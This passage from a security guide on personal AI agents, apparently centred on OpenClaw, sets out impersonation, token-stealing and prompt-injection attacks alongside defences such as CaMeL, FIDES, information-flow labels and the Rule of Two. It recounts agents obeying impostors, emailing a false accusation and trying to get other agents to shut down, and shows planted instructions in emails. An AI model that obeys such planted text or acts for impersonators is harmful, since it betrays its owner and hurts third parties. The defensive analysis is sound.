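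Several researchers had already tried to impersonate the owner and failed, so the weakness was not obvious, but exploiting it took no technical skill. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same method to get Ash to email its contacts a made-up accusation against someone.

The researcher's user ID was the same in both channels, but Ash checked it in only one. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions so that it can check the ID in every channel. That would help, but the model would still do the checking, and someone might persuade it to skip the check. A gateway can compare the ID in ordinary code before any message reaches the model.

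OpenClaw's current lists for Telegram accept only numeric user IDs. If the owner enters a username during set-up, OpenClaw looks up the corresponding ID. The dangerouslyAllowNameMatching option, which OpenClaw's *Network exposure* lists for Discord, Slack and several other channels, matches senders by name instead and is best left off.

Even a stable identifier shows only which account sent a message. If someone steals a friend's unlocked phone, the thief's messages will pass every check that the friend's own messages would pass.

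### Why approval should stay in one app

An identifier has no meaning outside the app that issued it. OpenClaw keeps a separate list of paired senders for each channel, so an owner who has approved a friend on Telegram must approve them again on Discord. This is a nuisance, but if approval carried over, an attacker could choose whichever app made it easiest to take over the friend's account or open one in the friend's name.

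OpenClaw lets an owner link one person's accounts so that they share a session. The owner should confirm each account separately before linking them, because anyone who takes over one account may gain access to the conversation from the others.

Sometimes a person uses one app to make a claim about an account in another. A researcher in the study emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents refused to believe this. They then messaged the Discord account to check, and the owner replied that it was genuine. The agents were right, but a thief in control of the account would have given the same reply.

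An owner needs a way, outside the messaging apps, to stop a stolen account from giving the agent instructions. With OpenClaw, they can remove the account from the list of approved senders on the computer that runs the gateway.

### A personal tool in a shared setting

OpenClaw's developers object to findings like these because they support a gateway only for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other. They do not support sharing one among people who may attack one another, and they close vulnerability reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway. On this view, the study's results were predictable because the researchers gave many people access to a personal tool.

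This is a mostly fair defence of the software. The twenty people were not a mutually trusting team, since the organisers had encouraged them to break the agents, and the organisers had placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. Under today's default pairing policy, a stranger's direct message would not have reached the model.

The objection is less convincing as a reason for owners to ignore the results. OpenClaw supports group chats and multiple users within a trusting team, and colleagues or relatives who trust each other still have emails they want to keep private. Some of the attacks also arrived in the agents' mailboxes, and a personal agent that answers email deals with many people even if it has only one user.

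### Callers that bypass the messaging apps

A gateway also accepts network connections from programs, such as the owner's phone app or a control page in the browser. These programs can change the gateway's settings, including its lists of approved senders, so they need their own access controls.

By default, OpenClaw's gateway binds to loopback, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. The container images, however, listen more widely by default. The gateway also requires authentication, usually with a token, a long secret that the caller must present. If the owner has not configured valid authentication, the gateway refuses connections.

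The server also needs to check connections from browsers, because a web page can open a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, to a server other than the one the page came from. The browser adds an origin header naming the page's site, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection. Loopback binding does not block these connections because the browser runs on the owner's computer and executes code from every page the owner visits.

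CVE-2026-25253 shows how an attacker can get past both loopback binding and a token. The security company behind depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) found one flaw with an automated audit of the code, and a researcher there combined it with another. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) and The Hacker News (2026), the attack worked as follows:

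1. The owner clicked a crafted link or visited a hostile page. This opened OpenClaw's control page with a parameter, gatewayUrl, that gave the attacker's server as the gateway's address.
2. The control page trusted the parameter, connected to the attacker's server as soon as it loaded, and sent the stored token.
3. The attacker could then reach the real gateway through the owner's browser. The gateway did not check the origin header, so it accepted connections from any website, and the attacker now had the token.
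4. With the owner's authority, the attacker could change the sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the computer.

The whole attack chain took milliseconds. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists versions before 2026.1.29 as affected, and its 3 February assessment records a proof-of-concept exploit. The attacker didn't need to send a chat message or manipulate a model, so neither pairing nor a model more resistant to manipulation would have stopped the attack.

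OpenClaw's browser extension had a similar weakness. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22354 · Npm · Moltbot+1*, a local service for the extension checked that a connection came from the same computer, but it did not require a secret or block connections from other websites. With the extension active, a hostile page could potentially steal login cookies from other open tabs. The fix added a secret and an origin check.

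A token should also go to as few programs as possible, because any program that uses the gateway's shared token over its web interface gets full operator access, even if it requests less access. OpenClaw can give some callers narrower permissions, but OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.3.24 that let a caller without administrator rights change the lists of approved senders. Anyone assessing an installation should therefore check who can edit these lists as well as who is on them.

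To reach the gateway from a phone, owners have to allow some outside connections. OpenClaw advises leaving the gateway on loopback and connecting over Tailscale, a private networking service, instead of opening the gateway to the home network. The phone can join with a setup code that contains the gateway's address and a short-lived token, and the owner should guard that code like a password. By default, the owner must approve any device that connects from elsewhere, but the gateway approves direct loopback connections automatically.

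### A hostile message from a trusted friend

All these controls identify who delivered a text, but someone else may have written it. In another of the study's cases, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with instructions for each. When someone reminded Ash to check the date, it followed the new instructions and tried to get other agents to shut down.

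A forwarded message creates the same problem without that preparation. Suppose the owner has paired a friend, Ana, on Telegram. A stranger sends Ana a message about a missed parcel, with an instruction near the end for any assistant that reads it. Ana forwards the message to the owner's agent and asks whether it is a scam.

The gateway finds Ana's numeric ID on the list and correctly starts a run, so the model receives the stranger's instruction as part of a request from an approved sender. If Telegram marks the text as forwarded, the strict context setting may be able to remove it, but then the agent can't answer Ana's question. If she copies and pastes the text instead, the gateway receives it as an ordinary message from Ana. Separating her question from the stranger's words requires marking message content even after the gateway has admitted the message.

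## Recording where text came from and acting on the record

Suppose the owner of the parcel-message assistant asks it to forward Ben the travel itinerary that Ana emailed. Ana copied most of the itinerary from a booking site and didn't notice a line near the end telling any assistant that handles the message to send a copy to a second address. As with the parcel message that Ana forwarded, checking the sender won't catch this line. The assistant needs a record of which words came from the owner and which came from the email, and some part of the system has to act on that record.

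A developer can state in the prompt where text came from, have a separate model read the text, or have ordinary code attach labels to the data. Labels give the strongest protection, but they stop an assistant from finishing many everyday tasks.

### Marks inside the prompt

The simplest method is to put the record in labels around the outside text. In OpenClaw, the gateway does this before the model receives text from a web page, an email or an attached document. It puts boundary markers around the text to identify it as external and untrusted, and adds a line of source metadata and, for some kinds of content, a longer security notice. For some files the metadata gives the source only as "External", which does little to identify it because nearly everything the assistant reads is external.

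The wrapper also removes forged role tokens. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. Some programs for running models at home convert the written form of these tokens into actual tokens, even in the middle of a web page. Someone who puts the marker for a system turn in a page could then make the rest of the page look like the developer's instructions. OpenClaw deletes the markers of several common model families from outside text before the model receives it. OpenAI and Anthropic clean the text sent to the models they host.

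Deleting the tokens fixes only one weakness. As David C pointed out, the markers are themselves just tokens, so the model may still follow instructions inside them, and the wrapper cannot block a call to the mail tool. The task makes this harder because the owner has asked the assistant to use the text inside the markers. An attacker can also write the line to read like part of the itinerary, perhaps as a note that a travel companion needs a copy. The model then has to classify the note as either a fact about the trip or an instruction from the attacker.

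The wrapper is still worth having because it adds very little overhead. OpenClaw has three settings named allowUnsafeExternalContent that switch it off, one each for incoming automatic triggers, Gmail and scheduled jobs. Anyone reviewing an installation should check that all three settings are disabled.

### A separate reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the owner's request and can use the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The line in Ana's email may take over the quarantined model completely, but that model can only produce text, so the protection depends on where that text goes.

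Suppose the acting model needs the date of Ana's flight. The quarantined model returns a date, and ordinary code checks that the output is a valid date before passing it on. An attacker can make the date wrong, but a valid date can't contain an instruction to email anybody. The same goes for a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list the developer wrote beforehand.

Ordinary code can't check a free-text summary in the same way. The email might steer the quarantined model into writing that Ana flies on Friday and that her assistant should also send the itinerary to a second address. Ordinary code can't distinguish this from a legitimate summary, so the text goes straight into the context of the model that can send mail. OpenClaw recommends a similar set-up, in which a reader agent without tools summarises untrusted content for the main agent. This probably stops some attacks, because the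 summary may leave out the attacker's instruction, but the main agent still reads text that a stranger influenced. OpenClaw also lets every agent message every other agent by default, so the owner has to restrict which agents the reader can contact.

Some fields that look fixed can still hold text chosen by an attacker. A hotel's name is free text, so somebody could put a prompt in it, as with the fake restaurant on Google Maps. In this case, the attacker wants to supply an email address, which will pass a format check.

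Willison's pattern never shows free text to the privileged model, which receives only a reference, such as "summary 1", and can tell the runtime to display or send the corresponding text. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this leaves a gap. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan without seeing the notes. The quarantined model then reads the address from notes that an attacker has edited, and the document goes to the attacker. The attacker changed only the address used in the plan, and the runtime had no record of where that address came from.

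### Rules for labels

With labels, ordinary code keeps that record for every value. A label has two parts. Integrity shows whether an outsider could have written the data, and confidentiality shows who may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps:

1. When a tool returns data, code outside the model attaches a label. The model can't change it.
2. When the system combines several pieces of data, the result takes the lowest integrity among them. Only people who may read all of the pieces may read the result.
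3. Before each tool call, code compares the labels with the tool's policy. It allows the call, refuses it or asks the owner.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for combining read permissions. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then anything derived from both x and y may be read only by R(x) ∩ R(y), the people in both sets. In Microsoft's example, the rule prevents a leak even though there is no attacker. An assistant answers mail for Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who shouldn't know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the assistant has read both emails, the readers of any reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

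An integrity label can also be a set, containing everyone who may have written the data. When two values are combined, the result's label is the union of their sets, because anyone in either set could have contributed. Most systems use only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted".

Labels are hard to track through a language model because nobody can be sure which words in the context influenced an answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the model's output takes the combined label of everything it has read. A single untrusted email therefore makes the rest of the conversation untrusted.

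For Ana's itinerary, the labels look like this:

| Value | Where it came from | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request to forward the itinerary to Ben | The owner typed it | Trusted | Anyone |
| Ben's address | The owner's contacts | Trusted | Owner |
| Ana's email | The mail tool | Untrusted | Owner and Ana |
| The itinerary | Ana's email | Untrusted | Owner and Ana |
| The second address | Ana's email | Untrusted | Owner and Ana |

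The mail tool's policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text in the body, because forwarding would otherwise be impossible. A call that sends the itinerary to Ben passes. A call that sends it to the second address stops before the mail tool runs, because that address came from the email. If the model puts both addresses in one call, the recipient list takes the lower integrity of the two and the whole call stops.

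Confidentiality is less straightforward because Ben isn't among the readers of Ana's email, so a strict rule would block the forwarding that the owner asked for. Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages avoids this by allowing a message to reach new readers if the call comes from a trusted context, meaning that the model had read nothing untrusted when it produced the call. This lets the owner share Ana's itinerary more widely while preventing text in her email from causing the model to do so.

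The table treats the owner's contacts as trusted. If the phone automatically adds contacts from incoming mail, a stranger could add a fake entry for Ben, and the table would wrongly label it as trusted.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, combines labels with Willison's two models. For the itinerary, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that finds Ana's latest email, extracts the itinerary, looks up Ben's address and sends the message.
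2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a labelled variable, which the privileged model never sees.
3. To extract the itinerary, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and gives the answer the same label as the email.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tool's policy against the arguments and everything they derive from.

The line about a second recipient reaches only the quarantined model. By then the program already exists, and its one call to the mail tool uses Ben's address. The policy matters more if the owner asks the assistant to send the itinerary to "the colleague Ana mentions". The program then has to take the address from the email, which makes the recipient untrusted, so the interpreter either refuses or asks the owner.

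This safety requires the privileged model to plan without seeing the contents of the emails. If the itinerary is in an attachment or spread over three emails, the program works only if the plan already handles that case.

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and plants attacks in the data that tools return. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as saying that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. That seems right for the attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The rerun connected CaMeL to the benchmark through a competitor's adapter, which may have lowered CaMeL's results.

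CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected agent. In tests with GPT-4o, an older model, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task.

### FIDES: hiding only what lowers the label

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model work step by step instead of writing the whole program first. After each tool call, the runtime compares the label of each field in the result with the conversation's label. If reading a field would lower the conversation's integrity, the runtime stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

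The model can pass a hidden variable to another tool by name, and the runtime fills in the contents. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable and specify the type of answer to return. Or it can open the variable and read it, but the whole conversation then takes on the variable's label.

Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label, because an attacker can convey little through a small answer. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text has no limit. If the owner asks the assistant to check for a meeting request and add it to the calendar, a policy can let the model act on a yes derived from an untrusted email but not on a paragraph.

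For the itinerary, the model sees that Ana has written and that the body is in a variable. It has the quarantined model extract the itinerary into a second variable, then calls the mail tool with that variable and Ben's address. If an agent read the email directly, its whole conversation would become untrusted, and under Microsoft's sample policy it would then need approval to send the itinerary even to Ben.

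Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which could still open its variables and act on their contents. With checks, no attack succeeded against either. The scoring program counted three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected them by hand and judged that none was real.

The next table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

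| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed half the tasks on average across the four settings, while the unprotected agent completed about 84%. Hiding data helped in every setting except travel. The travel policies allow many tools to run on untrusted data, so hiding it only confused the model. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate in travel from 41% to 68%.

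Some of the lost tasks would fail with any model. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks these by design, because its labels don't distinguish a bill the owner wants paid from one a stranger planted.

The perfect security result also calls for a little caution, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline, but a developer labelling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. The test also left out the restriction on answer types, so it didn't measure how well that restriction works.

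Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES in May 2026 as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). It hides untrusted results by default and treats the output of any unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this default as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgot to label a tool that reads private mail, the mail would be marked as public. Developers should label every tool that returns private data, or change the default label.

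### What has improved in 2026

Newer models fail fewer tasks because of these restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

But they had switched the tool policies off, so these figures measure only the loss from planning before reading. In some settings, the policies seem to add a loss at least as large. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching them on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes. *SPA* (2026) tested a different system that also plans first. Without the system's label checks, only four of 949 attacks succeeded. The checks stopped those four but cut the share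 of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly by refusing to pass untrusted data to a tool that required trusted arguments.

All four attacks stopped by giving up 24 points were in the banking tasks, where a successful attack is likely to be expensive. Since 24 points seems a lot to lose for stopping four attacks, a sensible compromise is to require trusted arguments only for tools that pay, send or unlock, and to let the other tools accept untrusted data.

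Other work tries to help the agent finish a task after a refusal. *FIDES* and *CaMeL* can both leave the model to guess at another way to finish, so *Environment Steering* (2026) tells the model which rule its call broke and lets it try again. On the AgentDyn benchmark, the system completed 61% of tasks with no successful attacks, while nine other defences either completed far fewer or let many attacks through. Naming the broken rule accounted for 6.5 percentage points of that, while a generic error message gained nothing. The comparison used one model, Qwen3 235B. *APPA* (2026) uses ordinary code to search a list of registered steps for a permitted way to continue.

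A system can also take the policies into account from the start when it plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that FIDES needed 1.7 times fewer human approvals than an ordinary agent with label checks. The paper's own planner, PRUDENTIA, needed even fewer than FIDES without completing fewer tasks.

Retries can leak secrets. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that tries again after a failure, and no labels cover this loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts reveal all of it. Any system that retries after a refusal should include the loop in its tracking.

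They found a second leak in how CaMeL labels variables. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the owner's bank balance is low. If the balance is low, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If it is high, the program skips the change and the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would have trouble getting CaMeL to write such a program, because the model that writes it reads no outside text, but the labels still guarantee less than they appear to.

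Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which every operation carries labels forward, and they verified this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Even with label checks always on, an agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies. Attacks still succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked, so the proof about how labels spread does not guarantee that every attack will fail.

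CaMeL checks its policies while the program is running, so a refusal can come after some of the work is done (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The assistant might tell Ben that an itinerary is on its way and then be blocked from sending it. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a compiler check each piece of model-written code before any of it runs. The compiler checks which tools the code uses and, with an optional extension, where the data may flow. If a check fails, none of that code runs, and the model gets the error message and another try. LACUNA solved 76% of 392 customer-service-style tasks, about the same as an ordinary agent, though those tasks didn't test it against injected text.

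### Where the record gets lost

All of this depends on the label staying with the text, and it is most easily lost when text passes between two agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL: one took requests, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the database contained an instruction to email the data elsewhere. The agent that took the request correctly kept the database text away from its own planning model. It then pasted the summary into a plain-language request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent wrote a program that messaged Julie and also sent the email.

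Their repair gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for labelled data, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains tool output. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. The 12.9% average depends partly on which models were tested. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result doesn't show immunity, since the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model.

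A reader agent that hands a summary to OpenClaw's main agent has the same weakness. A runtime that shortens a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary also has it if the runtime records the summary as its own text. The rule for derived data covers both kinds of summary, as well as any notes the agent saves to memory, but only if the developer applies the rule to them.

On a phone, the record often breaks before the assistant receives anything:

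- **Screenshots.** One image may contain the owner's draft, a friend's message and an advertisement, with nothing to show who wrote which words. The safe choice is to label the whole image untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, and its planner has to write long programs that cover whatever might appear there. A run on 17 tasks cost $5.40, or $11.57 with an extra check against the page's underlying structure.
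- **The clipboard.** Copying keeps the words but no dependable record of the page or person they came from. An app can usually tell when the owner pastes into its input box, and it can label that part of the prompt untrusted. A clipboard suggestion from the keyboard may look the same as typing.
- **Forwarded messages.** Even when an app marks a message as forwarded, the mark may show only that there was an earlier author, without saying who it was.
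- **Intents.** An Android app that receives shared text may be able to learn which app sent it. It doesn't learn who wrote the text, so an article shared from a browser and a sentence that the owner typed there can arrive looking identical.

Notifications come with a slightly better record of their origin. Android gives the assistant the identity of the app that posted each one, which the app can't fake. But the sender's name is only text that the app supplies, so the label can state as fact that a message came from WhatsApp but not that Ana sent it.

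Developers also lose information when they give everything in a repository or app the same label. According to Microsoft, GitHub's tools for agents can label everything from a private code repository as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into that repository, the customer's words are then labeled trusted too. A personal assistant would make the same mistake if it trusted everything in its owner's notes app, where people paste text from many sources. Text whose author is unknown should be labeled untrusted.

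### False facts and allowed actions

Ben can still get the wrong itinerary even if the labels work perfectly. The mail policy allows untrusted text in the body, so an attacker can change the departure from nine o'clock to eleven without adding a recipient or using a forbidden tool. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Requiring a trusted body would prevent both attacks, but then the assistant couldn't forward anything that someone else had written.

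An attacker can also choose between actions that the owner has already allowed. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to unlock the front door if a message says that the courier is outside. CaMeL would write a program with that condition in it, and a stranger's message could meet the condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the attacker has added no new step to the program, but the owner may consider it one. A yes or no from an untrusted message can't contain an instruction, but it can still cause the door to unlock, so the policy for a lock should require even a yes or no to come from a trusted source.

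Costa and colleagues check tool calls but treat the assistant's replies to its owner as harmless, so a false warning about the owner's bank account could pass from an email into a summary. An app that keeps labels can at least show where each claim came from. An owner who sees that the departure time comes from the text of Ana's email and not from the airline can check it before Ben books a taxi.

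## Limiting what the agent may do on each route

The inventory for the parcel-message assistant listed "every tool" in every row, so anyone who could get a sentence into a calendar invitation might have been able to make the assistant unlock the front door. Labels can block some of the resulting tool calls, but it is simpler not to give the door-lock tool to any run that reads an invitation.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

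Willison, who proposed the two-model design, says an agent has the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A single injection can then make the agent send the private data to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents that theft. But the trifecta only covers data theft, and a stranger could get an agent to open the front door without stealing any data.

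Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file, placing an order or unlocking a door. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

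Meta applies the rule to Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads its owner's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to an attacker. To remove A, the developer lets the bot read only email from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. To remove B, the developer runs it in a test environment without real data. To remove C, the developer lets it send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

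Every pair of properties that the Rule of Two allows still leaves some harm possible, and Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) overstates the rule's protection by labelling every pair "Safe".

An assistant with only A and B can read a stranger's message and the owner's mail but cannot act on either. The stranger can still make it give the owner a false phone number for the bank, which the owner may then call. C is also easy to leave on by accident, because opening a web address sends the address to whoever runs the site, and an agent can put private data in it. The travel assistant in Meta's example therefore opens only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself.

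Meta expects an injection to have "no meaningful impact" on an agent that has only A (untrusted input) and C (the ability to change state or communicate externally). That is true in a test environment, but in a home it depends on what the developer counts as a sensitive system. The calendar attack that opened windows through Gemini didn't need any private data. Under Meta's rule, a developer who classes the heating as sensitive has to restrict the agent's access to it, but one who considers it a convenience can let an agent that reads strangers' text control the boiler. The agent could also send spam, which Meta lists among the threats that the rule does not address.

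B and C without A is the hardest pair to achieve, because even a close friend's email can contain a stranger's words, like the line Ana copied from the booking site. Without such text, the agent can still make mistakes with the owner's data.

The rule is still a good first check because a developer can apply it to a list of tools without predicting how the model will behave.

### Choosing the tools before the model reads

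A tool profile is the list of tools that the runtime will run for an agent. The runtime has to choose the profile before the model reads any outside text, because afterwards the attacker may influence which tools the model asks for. For an assistant with several routes, it could work like this:

1. The owner types a request. The runtime notes any recipients the owner has named while the context contains no outside text.
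2. Before fetching anything from a route, ordinary code looks up the route's profile and removes every tool that isn't in it.
3. The runtime fetches the text and gives it to the model. It refuses any call to a removed tool, because a model can write a call to a tool that is no longer on its list.
4. If the run then reads from a second route, the runtime keeps only the tools that both profiles allow.
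5. The removed tools come back only in a new session with an empty context.

If T(r) is the set of tools a run may use after reading from route r, a run that has read from both mail and the calendar may use only the tools in both sets, T(mail) ∩ T(calendar). The rule for combining read permissions also uses the intersection, for the same reason.

Meta allows a similar change in the middle of a session. An agent can browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It must not regain that ability in the same session, because its context now holds both strangers' text and private data.

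OpenClaw sets profiles for each agent, so an owner who wants a separate profile for each route needs several agents. It offers a strict starting configuration that uses the "messaging" profile and denies the tool groups for automation, files and running programs, along with two tools for starting and messaging other sessions. Owners can then add tools back for agents they trust. The default is much looser and lets the agent run commands on the host computer without asking.

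A profile set for one agent overrides the global profile, so a strict global setting may have no effect on the agent that reads mail. The `openclaw security audit` command checks for this. OpenClaw's Gmail trigger gives each email its own session, but the agent in that session keeps all its usual tools, so an agent that reads untrusted mail needs its own restrictions. For automatic triggers, OpenClaw recommends the messaging profile or something stricter. Stricter is better for mail from strangers, because an agent that can send messages still has property C.

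### Accounts, credentials and recipients

A bug in the runtime could let a forbidden call through, so it helps if another company's server also enforces the limit. If the assistant's token for the mail account allows only reading, the mail provider will reject any attempt to send a message, even if the runtime lets it through. Many tokens, however, allow far more than the task needs, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

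A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection attack while it is valid. The runtime should also keep tokens out of the prompt so that the model never receives them and can't repeat them.

Separate accounts limit the damage further. For an agent shared within a company, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated browser profile and accounts, with no personal Apple or Google account signed in. The owner of a personal assistant can't follow this advice completely because they want it to read their personal mail. They could still give it a separate shop account with a low spending limit, and share one calendar with it instead of the whole Google account.

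The mail tool can have a fixed recipient as well. When the owner asks the assistant to forward Ana's itinerary to Ben, the runtime looks up Ben's address before it opens Ana's email. The tool then accepts a message but no address, so the line in her email about a second recipient can't add one.

### When one agent can call another

Dividing an assistant into agents with small profiles doesn't help much if they can use each other's tools. By default, OpenClaw lets every agent connect to every other, so four agents have 12 one-way connections. This holds even when the list of allowed agents is empty, so an owner can't block the connections by emptying the list.

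Suppose a reader agent handles strangers' mail and can do nothing except message other agents, while a home agent controls the door lock and never reads mail. The reader has A and B but appears to lack C because it can't contact anyone outside. The home agent has B and C. A stranger emails the reader, telling it to ask the home agent to unlock the door, and the home agent receives what looks like a normal request from another of the owner's agents. Together, the two agents have all three properties. Meta's rule applies within a session, but the attacker's text has crossed from one session to another.

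An agent's real permissions therefore include the tools of every agent it can reach, directly or through others. To check a set-up, the owner can draw an arrow for each permitted connection and follow the arrows from every agent that reads outside text. If the arrows lead to the lock, a stranger may be able to open the door, even if the first agent's own tools are harmless.

The owner can turn these messages off by setting `tools.agentToAgent.enabled` to false, or name the permitted agents in `tools.agentToAgent.allow`. If the reader has to pass on a summary, the receiving agent should process it with only the tools allowed for mail.

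### AppFunctions on Android

Android has to control similar calls between an assistant and the phone's other apps. AppFunctions, which is still experimental, lets an app offer individual actions to an agent, such as creating a note. Google's Android Developers page *android.app.appfunctions* describes agents as "trusted, system-privileged applications". Gemini already uses AppFunctions for calendars, notes and tasks, and can fetch pictures from Samsung's Gallery app on the Galaxy S26, according to 9to5Google.

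AOSP Books' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an unofficial guide to Android's source code, describes how a call works:

1. The app's developer declares the function in a file, and Android indexes it so that agents can find it.
2. The agent sends Android a request with the app, the function and its arguments.
3. Android checks that the agent holds the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission.
4. It checks that the agent is on a list of approved agents, which comes from the device's configuration and an additional setting on the phone.
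5. It checks whether this agent has access to this app.
6. If the function is enabled, Android calls the app's service, which accepts calls only from the system, and returns the result to the agent.

The approved list also affects what an agent can see. The Android code change *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (MingWei, 2025) made protected function listings visible only to callers that have the permission and are valid agents.

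The access check in step 5 uses a record for each pair of agent and app. The system can grant access in advance, the user can grant or deny it, and a developer can change it with a command-line tool. In principle, an owner could let an assistant use the notes app but not the bank's app.

According to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager* documentation from August 2026, Android by default gives callers "always allow" access to any app whose developer has not declared support for user control. The owner can restrict or block this access in settings, and Google plans to stop honouring the developer's declaration in a future release. Until then, an owner who never opens those settings may have given an approved assistant access to many apps.

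For apps that support user control, the agent can open a session and ask the owner for access to particular apps. Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession* says this consent can last the whole session, so the agent doesn't have to ask twice about the same app. The session closes when it reaches a time limit. Adding another app may require a new approval, according to Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession.UpdateParams.Builder*.

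This is convenient, but it leaves the assistant open to prompt injection. The owner approves a whole app before the assistant has read anything in it. If the assistant may use the mail app to find a booking, it may also be able to call the app's function for sending mail. After the owner has consented, a stranger can send an email that instructs the assistant to call that function.

The app's developer can disable a function, but can't easily allow it for only some agents. From Android's API version 37, the service that handles these calls always receives an empty value for the calling agent's name. Google wants functions to behave consistently for every caller, so an app can't let one agent only read messages and another only send them.

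An assistant that is blocked from calling an app's function for sending mail may still be able to press the send button. Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes Computer Control, an upcoming interface through which a preloaded assistant can operate an app's screen. The app's developer chooses what to offer through AppFunctions, but Computer Control works without any change to the app. A permission table should therefore count screen control as access to everything in the app.

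### The field that records why a call happened

AppFunctions has an optional field that seems useful for setting permissions by route. An agent can use it to label the source of a call as a user's query, a task the user scheduled, or "other" with a description. The agent can also attach a link to the original request.

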